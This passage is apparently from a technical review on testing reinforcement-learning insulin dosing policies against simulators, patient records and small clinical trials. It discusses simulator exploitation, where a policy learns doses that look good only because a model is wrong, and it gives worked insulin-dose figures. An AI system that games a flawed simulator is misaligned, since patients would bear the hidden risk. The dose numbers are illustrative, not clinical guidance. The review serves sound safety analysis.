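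The last column matters most for reinforcement learning because simglucose implements the 2008 version. The same insulin caused 37 lows in patients but only 19 in that version, even though the researchers picked the best match out of 100 for every trace. This is the clearest clinical evidence that the 2008 equations make large doses look too safe.

The 2013 version matches the clinical data much more closely, but its lows last too long. It produces fewer episodes than the patients had but about 50% more time below 70 mg/dL, so each episode lasts roughly 1.8 times as long. One possible cause is that staff treated the patients' lows with sugar, which the simulation left out.

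Picking the best of 100 virtual adults also makes a match easier to find. If each adult independently had only a 5% chance of resembling a given trace, at least one would resemble it 99.4% of the time. The simulator can still fail this test, as the 2008 version did at low glucose, but passing doesn't mean that it could have predicted the trace in advance.

The matched patients and virtual adults were often quite different, with carbohydrate ratios that differed by 67% on average. Visentin argues that the virtual adults' ratios are ideal, and that many of the patients would have avoided high or low glucose with a ratio closer to their match's. When he allowed only virtual adults with similar ratios, he still found a match for all but eight traces, each of which contained an episode of low glucose.

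More seriously, no single virtual adult could match the data from both a person's dinner and their breakfast the next morning. Visentin expected this because the simulator was designed for single meals. But a policy trained on one virtual patient for years of simulated days relies on that patient matching the same person from meal to meal.

### Evidence for a whole day

Visentin next fitted the 2013 equations to longer recordings from 47 adults at six European centers. Each had three 23-hour stays with a dinner, a breakfast and a lunch, which gave 141 traces. The fit looked for the parameters that minimize

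(z − G)ᵀ Σ_z⁻¹ (z − G) + (s − μ)ᵀ Σ_s⁻¹ (s − μ)

where z is the measured glucose, G the simulated glucose and s the logarithms of the parameters. The first term penalizes a poor fit to the measurements. The second penalizes parameters far from the average μ of the simulator's own population, and the two Σ matrices set how strict each penalty is. The second term is necessary because many combinations of parameters produce the same glucose curve. Slow absorption of food and a strong insulin effect, for example, can both keep glucose flat after a meal.

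The equations fit the data well only after Visentin let insulin sensitivity differ between breakfast and the later meals. Letting meals differ in how fast they are absorbed was not enough on its own. With both changes, the model explained an average of 96% of the variation in each trace.

This is good evidence that the equations are flexible enough to describe a real day, but weaker evidence that they could predict one, because Visentin fitted and scored the model on the same readings. He also used measured blood insulin as an input, so the fit didn't test how insulin gets from the pump to the blood. And he cut the last few hours of each stay because they contained exercise, which the simulator doesn't model, so the comparison couldn't expose that omission.

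The sources also disagree about what the fit found. Resalat and colleagues report that insulin sensitivity in these patients was around 30% below the simulator's nominal values, while the thesis reports no significant difference. A 30% reduction would be large, since a unit of insulin would lower Adult 1's glucose by about 25 mg/dL instead of 36.

The daily pattern of insulin sensitivity came from the smaller study of 20 people who ate identical meals. Visentin called a person's sensitivity at a meal "low" if it was below 60% of that person's highest value. This gives seven possible daily patterns, which he assigned to virtual patients in the same proportions as in the 20 people. Two of the patterns occurred in only one person each, so each pattern's true share of patients could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

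Visentin and colleagues, who published the result in 2015, checked it by repeating the 20-person study with 100 virtual adults. The virtual adults' glucose rose highest after breakfast, as it had in the real participants. They cut the virtual boluses by about two units on average, because the simulator's ideal doses would have brought glucose back to target within three hours, while the real participants were still well above target after six. The check shows that the new code works as intended, but it doesn't test the simulator on new people, because the patterns came from the same 20 participants.

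Visentin and colleagues report that the finished 2017 version reproduces the daily variation in glucose seen in clinical data. Sun and colleagues, in their 2026 review, still classify its validation as "in silico", meaning done by simulation. None of these comparisons used simglucose.

### Doses that nobody gave

Even a perfect match with the clinical data would only test the simulator on the treatment that patients received in the trial. Coverage is the extent to which recorded data contain the situations and doses that a new policy would produce. Where coverage is missing, two simulators can both match every recording and still predict different effects of the policy on a patient.

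Take two invented models of Adult 1. In model A, every unit of insulin lowers glucose by 35.7 mg/dL. Model B is the same for boluses up to 8 units, but each further unit lowers glucose by half as much again, or 53.6 mg/dL. The biggest meal in the 47-person trial was a dinner of 80 grams, for which Adult 1 would take 8 units. If nobody in the records took more than that, both models produce the same glucose curve for every recorded meal. They get the same fit, the same error grid and the same time in range, and

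P(A | records) / P(B | records) = P(A) / P(B)

so the records leave the odds between the two models exactly where they were. Adding a thousand patients on the same treatment wouldn't help.

For an 80-gram dinner, a policy trained in model A could learn to give 12 units at once and then stop basal insulin for four hours, which withholds about 4 units. The total is the same as with an ordinary 8-unit bolus and basal insulin left running, but more of the insulin acts early and limits the rise after the meal, so the reward is higher. In model A, glucose returns to 120 mg/dL. If the real body behaves like model B, the four units beyond the first eight lower glucose by 71 mg/dL more than in model A, to about 49 mg/dL.

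Training could well lead a policy to doses above 8 units, because it tries the whole range of doses that the network can output, and no recordings have been used to correct the simulator's errors above 8 units.

Coverage also depends on which combinations of meals and boluses the data include. A dataset may contain every meal size from 0 to 120 grams and every bolus from 0 to 12 units, but never 8 units without food. A policy that gives insulin before a lunch the patient then skips would produce that combination.

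The UVA/Padova equations have some support beyond the recorded doses. Their developers gave 204 people without diabetes meals containing labelled glucose, then estimated separately how much glucose came from food, how much the liver released and how much the tissues used. They fitted each part of the model to its own inputs and outputs, so they didn't have to infer the effects of food and insulin from total glucose alone. However, these people made their own insulin. The parameters for absorbing injected insulin came from the literature, so the tracer study can't settle a choice like the one between models A and B.

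### Replaying a recorded day

Replay simulation tries to make better use of a real person's records. Vettoretti (2017), in *Type 1 diabetes patient decision-making modeling for the in silico assessment*, examines one version, called the net effect method. The general procedure is as follows:

1. Record one person's glucose, insulin and meals for a day.
2. Fit a glucose model f to the recordings.
3. At each moment, subtract the change in glucose that the model predicts from the change that occurred, and keep the remainder as a signal, w(t).
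4. Change the insulin.
5. Run the day again with the new insulin and the same w(t).

The rerun follows the equation

dG/dt = f(G, insulin, meals) + w(t)

Using w(t) is appealing because it contains the effects of everything the model leaves out, such as a walk, an argument or an unrecorded snack, so a simulator with no exercise equations can still produce a day with exercise. But if the insulin is unchanged, w(t) makes up for any error in the model and the rerun returns the recorded glucose exactly, so the match is no evidence that the model is accurate.

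The method fails because it assumes w(t) would have been the same under any treatment. Suppose a unit of insulin lowers someone's glucose by 50 mg/dL in reality but by only 35 mg/dL in the fitted model. The person took 4 units, which lowered their glucose by 200 mg/dL. The model attributes 140 of that to insulin, so the other 60 is included in w(t).

| Dose in the rerun | Fall in the replay | Real fall |
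|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 130 mg/dL | 100 mg/dL |
| 4 units | 200 mg/dL | 200 mg/dL |
| 6 units | 270 mg/dL | 300 mg/dL |

The error is (50 − 35) times the change in dose, which is 1.5 mg/dL for a change of 0.1 units and 30 mg/dL for a change of 2 units. At 6 units, the replay makes the larger dose look safer than it is.

Behavior causes a similar error. If the person had a low at 15:00 and ate 15 grams of sugar without recording it, the resulting rise in glucose becomes part of w(t). A rerun with less insulin avoids the low but still includes that rise. If the rerun uses more insulin, the low is deeper, but the simulated person eats no more sugar than before.

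Vettoretti tested the method in the UVA/Padova simulator, which provides the true effect of a changed treatment for comparison. The tests covered changes to basal insulin, changes to existing boluses, new boluses and added sugar. Vettoretti concludes that the method is valid only for small adjustments to basal insulin.

A learned policy changes far more than that and may replace the boluses altogether. Training on replayed days would also bring back the problem of fixed meals, because w(t) repeats at the same times in every run. A policy could then learn to dose for a snack that the person ate only once.

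### Learning the model from patient records

Another option is to drop the equations and train a neural network on records to predict how glucose responds to food and insulin. In *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023) examined whether such a network learns effects that make physiological sense. They used the OpenAPS Data Commons, which holds records donated mostly by users of home-built artificial pancreas systems. Of its 184 contributors, they kept 18 whose software recorded all their insulin. These 18 provided 1.6 million samples covering 19 years in total.

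The researchers compared three ways of predicting glucose five minutes ahead: an unconstrained network, a simpler network in which insulin could only lower glucose and food could only raise it, and the Hovorka equations. The unconstrained network had the lowest errors. Its median error was 1.9 mg/dL below the constrained network's and 3.5 below that of the Hovorka equations. (The equations were at a disadvantage, because the researchers adjusted them only for body weight.)

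They then calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, for 1,000 stretches of data. In the unconstrained network, insulin appeared to raise glucose slightly, with a net effect of +0.08 ± 0.04 over four hours. Food appeared to lower glucose at some points after a meal.

The positive sign is uncertain. If ±0.04 is a standard error, as in the paper's plots, the effect is only two standard errors from zero. The method also assumes that the inputs are independent, but larger insulin doses and larger meals tended to occur together in these records, with a rank correlation of 0.32. It is safer to conclude only that the network hadn't learned that insulin lowers glucose, which is still a serious flaw in a simulator for insulin dosing.

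The network's advantage over the Hovorka equations was largest, at 5.5 mg/dL, when glucose was low. Emerson and colleagues suspect that this comes from unrecorded sugar. People eat sugar to treat a low and often don't record it, so in the data low glucose seems to recover by itself. A policy trained in such a network could learn that lows are harmless because they always go away. Nobody seems to have tested this by training one, but it would be a serious simulator artifact that came directly from real data.

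### How a good forecast can hide a wrong response

The network can predict glucose well five minutes ahead while barely accounting for insulin. If a unit of insulin lowers Adult 1's glucose by 35.7 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours, the drop in each five-minute step is about 0.7 mg/dL. That is small compared with ordinary sensor noise, so a network loses little accuracy by getting insulin's effect wrong.

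Longer forecasts have a different problem. For Adult 1, the linear rule gives the total change in glucose from C grams of carbohydrate and D units of insulin as

change = 3.57 · C − 35.7 · D

If Adult 1 always takes one unit per 10 grams, then D = C/10 and the two terms cancel. But they also cancel in a model with both signs reversed:

change = −3.57 · C + 35.7 · D

Both models perfectly forecast glucose after every recorded meal. But when two units of insulin are given without food, glucose falls by 71 mg/dL in the correct model and rises by 71 mg/dL in the reversed one. Real people miscount carbohydrate and mistime boluses, which separates the effects of carbohydrate and insulin a little, but a network may not learn enough from those mistakes.

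*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* measures how this affects dosing. The researchers used simglucose to simulate 100 days for each of ten virtual adults, calculating boluses with the standard rule. They added carbohydrate-counting errors of up to 20% and shifted boluses by up to 15 minutes. For each adult, they trained a recurrent network on 70 of the days and compared it with the forecaster from Loop, an open-source artificial pancreas. Loop's forecaster has separate built-in effects for food and insulin.

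Next, they used each forecaster to choose the meal boluses. At every meal, a program drew 50 random doses, predicted four hours of glucose for each with the forecaster, and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk. Errors in the table are root mean squared, in mg/dL.

| Measure | Network | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 30 minutes, standard treatment | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| Error at 30 minutes, doses considered during control | 20.7 | 24.0 |
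| Error at 4 hours, doses considered during control | 54.1 | 49.9 |
| The same, for meal and dose pairs like those in training | 22.7 | 48.7 |
| The same, for pairs unlike those in training | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Time in range | 77.1% | 86.2% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.3% | 2.6% |

The network clearly predicts glucose more accurately than Loop under the standard treatment, which is the usual test. But when a controller uses the network to choose doses, glucose stays in range 9 percentage points less of the time than with Loop, and hypoglycemia is more common. The network's four-hour prediction error nearly triples for unfamiliar combinations of meal and dose, while Loop's hardly changes. The errors also imply that about 70% of the doses the controller considered were unfamiliar, so it relied mostly on the network's least accurate predictions.

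When the researchers simulated insulin doses without food, the network tended to predict a rise in glucose. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* recommends this kind of check, which is a good one because it takes minutes and needs no controller. To apply it to real patients, somebody would first have to measure how their glucose actually responds.

The experiment covers only ten virtual adults and one simple way of choosing boluses. The researchers suggest that the problem may be milder with records from closed-loop systems, which vary insulin more independently of food. But the OpenAPS records came from such systems, and the network of Emerson and colleagues still failed to separate the effects of insulin and food.

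### What recordings can and can't expose

Rare events are hard to find in trial data because trials are short. The 24 people in the 2014 comparison were observed for a combined total of 44 days. A fault that affects each person once a year would have had about an 11% chance of appearing in that time. Home records cover much longer periods, but they rarely show that an infusion set came loose or that the person was ill.

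More recordings of the same treatment don't add data on untried doses. To get that data, someone has to vary the insulin on purpose, as researchers did when they lowered 32 people's glucose in a clinic to check the 2013 revision. Ethics limits such experiments, and nobody should test the most dangerous doses.

| Simulator artifact | Can recordings expose it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No daily rhythm | Yes | The same person needs different parameters at breakfast and dinner |
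| Unrealistic sensor errors | Yes | Laboratory blood measurements show the true glucose level |
| Meals at fixed times | Yes, if people record their meals | Actual meal times can be compared with the schedule |
| Lows that are too mild | Partly | Mild lows occur in trials, but staff treat them before they become severe |
| No exercise | Only if the analysis keeps those hours | Researchers may remove exercise because the model can't describe it |
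| Wrong response to untried doses | No | Models that differ only at those doses fit the records equally well |
| Wrong response to insulin without food | Rarely | People usually take large doses with meals |
| No blocked infusion sets or illness | Rarely | Trials are short, and home records often don't identify the cause |

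## Judging a learned policy from patient records and trials

Patient records can't show how someone would have responded to doses they never took. Researchers often have only these records to rely on, because human trials are slow and risky. They can use data collected under another treatment to estimate how a new policy would perform, a method called off-policy evaluation, or they can let the policy propose doses to patients under supervision.

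### Reweighting old records

Importance weighting counts a stretch of recorded treatment more heavily if the new policy would have been likely to produce it. Take four hours of readings and doses from one patient. At decision t, the patient is in situation s_t and receives dose a_t. The old treatment gives that dose with probability β, and the new policy would give it with probability π. The weight of the record is the product of all the ratios:

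w = [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / β(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / β(a_T|s_T)]

and the new policy's estimated score is

(1/N) · Σ wᵢ · Gᵢ

where N is the number of records and Gᵢ is the total reward in record i. The formula contains no glucose model, so a mistake in simglucose's equations can't affect it.

Because the ratios are multiplied together, small differences in them can produce very different weights. Four hours contain 48 five-minute decisions. A ratio of 1.1 at every decision gives a weight of 1.1^48, or about 97, while a ratio of 0.9 gives a weight of about 0.006. The weights should average 1, so if ten records out of 1,000 have a weight of 97, those ten account for about 97% of the total weight in the estimate.

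A simple case shows how fast this gets worse. Suppose the old treatment picks between a smaller and a larger dose by tossing a coin, and the new policy picks the larger one with probability p. After T decisions, 1,000 records carry about as much information as

1,000 / [1 + (2p − 1)²]^T

equally weighted ones.

| How often the new policy picks the larger dose | Worth of 1,000 four-hour records | Worth of 1,000 one-day records |
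|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 57 |
| 60% | 152 | less than 1 |
| 70% | less than 1 | less than 1 |

The method can therefore judge a policy over a few hours if the policy barely differs from the old treatment. The learned policies in this field differ from the old treatment far more, and Fox and colleagues' test runs last ten days.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N makes the estimate steadier, but it doesn't add information. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used this version to evaluate a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Their records have seven time steps a day, so a ratio of 1.1 at every step multiplies to only about 2 over a day.

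Coverage can be especially poor in records from an automatic controller. If the controller always gives the same dose for the same readings, β is zero for every other dose, and no weighting can recover the effects of those doses.

Importance weighting also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the old doses. Say a man takes two units less than usual at lunch because he plans to go cycling, but doesn't record the ride. His glucose stays in range, so the smaller dose appears to be enough even without exercise. A policy that gives small lunchtime doses would then look better than it is.

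### Fitted models bring their own errors

Researchers can avoid the exploding weights by fitting a model to the records and calculating the new policy's score from it. One option is a model that predicts the next glucose reading from the current state and dose. The policy then runs in that model and can exploit the model's mistakes, as it could with simglucose.

Wang and colleagues trained their policy on a patient model they built from the hospital records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes. The model's forecasts, up to a day ahead, were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L, or 38 mg/dL. An error of that size matters because their reward gives the lowest score to anything below 70 mg/dL, and a predicted 100 could be a real 62. The model's estimated rewards correlated well with how often patients' glucose was in range (0.80, where 1 is perfect), but that check covers only doses that doctors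 had chosen. As a protection, Wang and colleagues penalized the policy during training for departing from the doctors' doses.

Fitted Q-evaluation skips the glucose forecast and learns the future reward directly. It trains a function Q so that, for each recorded step,

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed and s′ is the next situation, both taken from the recorded data. The dose that the *new* policy would give in s′ is a′, and γ is the discount factor. If nobody ever gave a′ in a situation like s′, the network's value for that dose is only a guess, and that guess affects the values of all earlier steps.

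### A simulated trial of regrouped records

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how misleading such an estimate can be. Hospital staff check glucose and adjust insulin at irregular times, but standard algorithms are built for regular time steps, so researchers often average the records into fixed windows, commonly of four hours. Of 50 reviewed studies that trained policies on health records, 43 had regrouped the data into regular steps. Only three had tested the policy in a human trial, and only one of those, by Wang and colleagues, was about insulin.

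Averaging patient records over hourly windows can make high glucose appear to follow the insulin increase it prompted, and a policy trained on those records learns from the reversed order. If a nurse measures 220 mg/dL at 14:05 and raises the insulin rate at 14:19, the program pairs the new rate with the readings from 13:00 to 14:00 and places the 220 after the increase. In the intensive care records that Frost and colleagues examined, the median delay between a high reading and an insulin increase was 14 minutes. Two events that far apart fall in the same clock hour about 77% of the time, which helps explain why hourly grouping reversed more than 70% of the pairs.

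To test how this affects treatment, the researchers modified simglucose so that the time between decisions could vary from 10 minutes to two hours. A partly trained policy stood in for a competent doctor and generated records of 10 million ten-minute steps, about 190 years of treatment. The researchers then trained three algorithms on four versions of these records and tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients that hadn't appeared in training.

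| Training records | Performance in the simulator | Retrospective estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original irregular timing | Both reward-seeking algorithms beat the simulated doctor | Fairly accurate |
| Regular ten-minute steps | Modest improvement with one algorithm | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour averages | No improvement on the simulated doctor | Far too high |
| Four-hour averages | All three algorithms did worse than the simulated doctor | Far too high |

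Policies trained on four-hour averages scored up to 60% lower than those trained on the original timing. For policies trained on averaged records, fitted Q-evaluation predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times the simulated doctor's, when in fact they only matched the doctor or did worse. So the standard check gave no warning, and it could have helped to justify a human trial. (Random dosing scores 0 on the scales behind both figures, so they don't translate into time in range.)

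Behavioral cloning, which copies recorded doses without optimizing for reward, had worse safety results. When it was trained on averaged records, nearly every run ended early because glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600 mg/dL. The reward-optimizing algorithms failed this way less often, though their failures also tended to be most frequent with averaged records.

This comes close to demonstrating simulator exploitation, with the averaged records serving as the faulty simulator. The reward is the same throughout, and only the apparent dynamics are false. Frost and colleagues suspect that the algorithms that maximize reward found doses that look good only in the averaged records. The behavioral cloning result complicates this explanation, because behavioral cloning doesn't maximize reward and so can't exploit the records. Some of the damage must therefore come from information lost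 in averaging.

This trial used simglucose both to generate the records and to evaluate the policies, so any flaw in its physiology affected both sides of the comparison. An accurate estimate here means an accurate prediction of what simglucose will do. The conditions were also easier than in a hospital, because the simulated doctor varied its doses at random and had no reasons for them that were missing from the records. The result matters more for hospital dosing and injections than for pumps, whose controllers already work in regular five-minute steps.

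### What two 2026 studies did with patient records

Papers on learned insulin dosing increasingly mention real patient data, but they may have used it to test something other than the doses. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, used the OhioT1DM records, which cover 12 people for eight weeks each. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each of a few possible doses and picks the dose with the highest estimate.

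The researchers built a simulated environment, started it from patient data and trained the network there for ten episodes, or five to ten weeks of experience, compared with 16.5 years per policy in Fox and colleagues' work. They planned much longer training for future work. They also adjusted how strongly the simulated insulin acts and how fast its effect fades until the results looked realistic to them.

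The abstract presents a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dL as an achievement, but in the body of the paper this number is the glucose level in a single simulated state at noon. A true average that low would be alarming, given the paper's reported time in range of 64.06%. Assuming no reading is below 40 mg/dL, at least 21% of readings would have to be below 70 mg/dL to produce a mean of 80.

The time in range is also hard to interpret. A forecasting network that gives no insulin gets 62.1% in the same comparison, so the figure seems to reflect predicted glucose levels, not the effect of treatment. Taku and colleagues analyzed one prediction in which the bolus raised predicted glucose. They attributed this to timing, but Emerson and colleagues' network had the same problem.

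None of the 12 people received the network's doses. Their records could have revealed forecasts that fail on noisy sensor data or at irregular mealtimes, but not a wrong insulin response in the environment where the policy learned to dose.

Basu and colleagues were more careful about what they concluded from their records. They trained a glucose model on a virtual adult and checked it on one person from the same OhioT1DM collection. The model's five-minute-ahead predictions fell in the same glucose zone as the real reading 91.31% of the time.

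The 91% score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers kept only readings between 70 and 200 mg/dL. Their "hypoglycemia" zone runs from 70 to 80, so the test included no actual hypoglycemia. They report that the model almost never confused high glucose with low, but the high zone starts at 130, so that mistake would require an error of at least 50 mg/dL over five minutes. They also left out every bolus the person took, which removed the largest insulin doses from the data, so the score is very weak evidence that the model responds correctly to insulin.

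The check could have revealed a model that drifts or handles sensor noise badly, but not one that makes glucose lows too mild or responds wrongly to a large dose. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that judging the dosing policies themselves would take a clinical trial.

### Agreement with doctors is not benefit

Researchers often get around this problem by measuring how close a policy's doses are to those that doctors gave. On past records, Wang and colleagues' system differed from the doctors by 1.10 units on average. In a separate comparison, a panel of three specialists set reference doses for 40 patients. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units, junior doctors' by 1.46 and senior doctors' by 0.95.

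These numbers show that the system doses like a fairly experienced doctor, but they can't show that it doses better, because any difference from the doctor's dose counts as an error, even an improvement. If doctors habitually gave two units too few, a perfect policy would have an error of two units and a policy that copied them would have an error of zero. An average error of 1.1 units could also hide rare large errors, since 19 doses in 20 could match exactly while the twentieth differs by 22 units.

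Wang and colleagues also found that patients did best when their actual dose was close to the system's recommendation. Differences in how stable the patients were could explain this even if following the system doesn't help. Stable patients are easy to dose, so the system and the doctor tend to agree on their dose, and they would do well anyway. Doctors depart from the usual dose when a patient is unstable, and those patients do worse whatever the system recommends.

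The specialists preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65% of blind comparisons. This is a better measure because the system can be rated above the doctor, but it is still based on the specialists' opinions about what would happen.

### Sixteen patients in a Shanghai hospital

Wang and colleagues' study is the most informative here because they went on to test the system in people. Sixteen inpatients with type 2 diabetes took part in 2022, each for up to five days. The treating doctor confirmed the insulin plan twice a day and could reject any recommendation. Patients ate standard meals at the usual times, had no exercise scheduled and kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged. The trial excluded people with ketoacidosis or planned surgery.

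| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose from finger-prick tests | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |

Nobody had severe hypoglycemia. This is evidence that the system can propose reasonable doses in a ward, and it is much stronger than any agreement score.

The 2.5 mmol/L fall in mean glucose during the trial isn't evidence that the system beats doctors, because there was no comparison group. Patients enter wards like the one in the trial because their glucose is poorly controlled, and it usually improves there. When the researchers planned the trial, they estimated from earlier patients that doctors' own adjustments would lower mean glucose by the same amount.

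The doctors accepted 90.2% of the system's recommendations, so about one in ten never reached a patient. If those were the dangerous ones, the system could be less safe on its own than it was in the trial, where doctors checked its recommendations.

Wang and colleagues don't compare the trial's outcome with a forecast from their patient model, so the trial gives no estimate of the simulator gap. It is even less informative about UVA/Padova, because the policy learned from hospital records of people with type 2 diabetes, and the trial's standard meals and lack of exercise removed two of the conditions that a simulator is most likely to get wrong.

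### Trials in type 1 diabetes

Human studies in type 1 diabetes are at an earlier stage. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes learned dose advisers as emerging research tools rather than established care. Two programs are examples of what researchers have tried, and there may be others.

The University of Virginia has added a learned component, BPS_RL, to AIDANET, its existing automated insulin system. BPS_RL gives priming boluses without user input. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) reports that a computer simulation helped win FDA approval for the trial. If that simulation used the same equations as the training simulator, it could not have revealed a policy that exploits them.

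The trial was planned for 16 adults. According to TrialX's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a copy of the registry entry, they first use the original system at home for a week, then spend three days in a hotel, and then use the system with the learned component at home for another week. In the hotel, each person uses both versions for 18 hours in random order, according to BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*. The home weeks always come in the same order, so practice with the equipment could also explain a difference between them.

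UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* describes a further Virginia study that lasts about nine weeks, with most visits by telephone. The order of the studies is sensible. The learned part also sits on top of a conventional controller that can reduce insulin afterwards, which should limit the harm from one bad bolus.

Researchers at McGill University built a phone app for people who inject insulin. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust doses for high-fat meals and for exercise after eating. The registry entry copied by Syfrah lists a target of 15 participants and a start in July 2021. Each person uses the app for four months, and the main outcome compares glucose after such meals in the first and last months, according to Trials.co. The study has no separate control group, so the app would look effective even if participants had simply become better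 at managing these meals. But the study does test the app on fat and exercise, both of which simglucose leaves out.

A trial of a neural-network insulin controller belongs on this list only if the network learned from reward. A network can instead learn to copy a conventional controller's doses, and a good result would then mostly reflect that controller. The University of Virginia's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* (2023) is a trial protocol, and how its network learned would need to be checked before it is added.

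### What a staged trial can catch

A trial can begin by running the policy on live readings while patients stay on their usual treatment, so that staff can review the doses it would have given. A unit error that made the basal rate sixty times too high would be obvious within hours. The review would also show whether the policy would give insulin shortly before lunch while glucose is flat, or after a false low caused by pressure on the sensor. It can't show how the policy's doses would affect patients, because the glucose readings still depend on the doses given under the usual treatment.

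Once patients receive the policy's doses with a doctor's approval, their glucose readings provide information that past records lack. If twelve units at dinner lower glucose more than the simulator predicted, the readings will show it the same evening. When the policy doses without a doctor's approval in a hotel, its doses affect the readings it receives next, so staff can see cycles of insulin and sugar that a doctor might have interrupted.

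Under supervision, staff could also test the policy by delaying lunch by an hour or adding a brisk walk after a correction dose, with glucose tests and sugar ready. A policy that relies on regular meals or on patients not exercising should then do worse than a simple controller under the same conditions.

Before the trial, researchers could use the simulator to forecast each system's results under the planned meals and schedule, and publish the forecasts. This would be the most useful addition, and it would take almost no extra work. Suppose the simulator predicts that a learned component will add 5 percentage points of time in range, but it adds only 1 in people. If the forecast for the original system was accurate, the 4-point shortfall is specific to the learned component and would suggest exploitation of the simulator.

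Sixteen people may be too few to estimate the average benefit precisely. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, the estimated average has a margin of error of about 4 points.

### What a short supervised trial misses

Rare lows are the clearest gap. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one severe low in a study if a learned policy causes one per person per year and every planned participant completes the study.

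| Study | Person-days with the learned system | Chance of seeing a once-a-year problem |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia trial, hotel stay | 12 | 3% |
| Shanghai hospital trial | up to 80 | up to 20% |
| Virginia trial, home week | about 112 | 26% |
| McGill app | about 1,800 | 99% |

A single low isn't enough evidence to blame the policy. Researchers would need about 23 person-years of data per group to reliably detect that a policy doubles the rate of severe lows from one to two per person per year. With 16 people in each group, that would take almost a year and a half.

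Supervision hides some of a policy's failures because staff treat low glucose early and notice a loose infusion set before the policy has been reacting to it for long.

Testing a controller during illness or unusual exercise takes a longer trial or deliberate planning. Few participants will catch the flu during a one-week study, and a trial may postpone participation for anyone who does. A scheduled walk doesn't test how the controller handles a day of skiing followed by a night of increased insulin sensitivity. These situations mostly occur after close supervision ends, so a longer home study needs to record them, along with every time the person overrode the system or ate sugar to prevent or treat low glucose.
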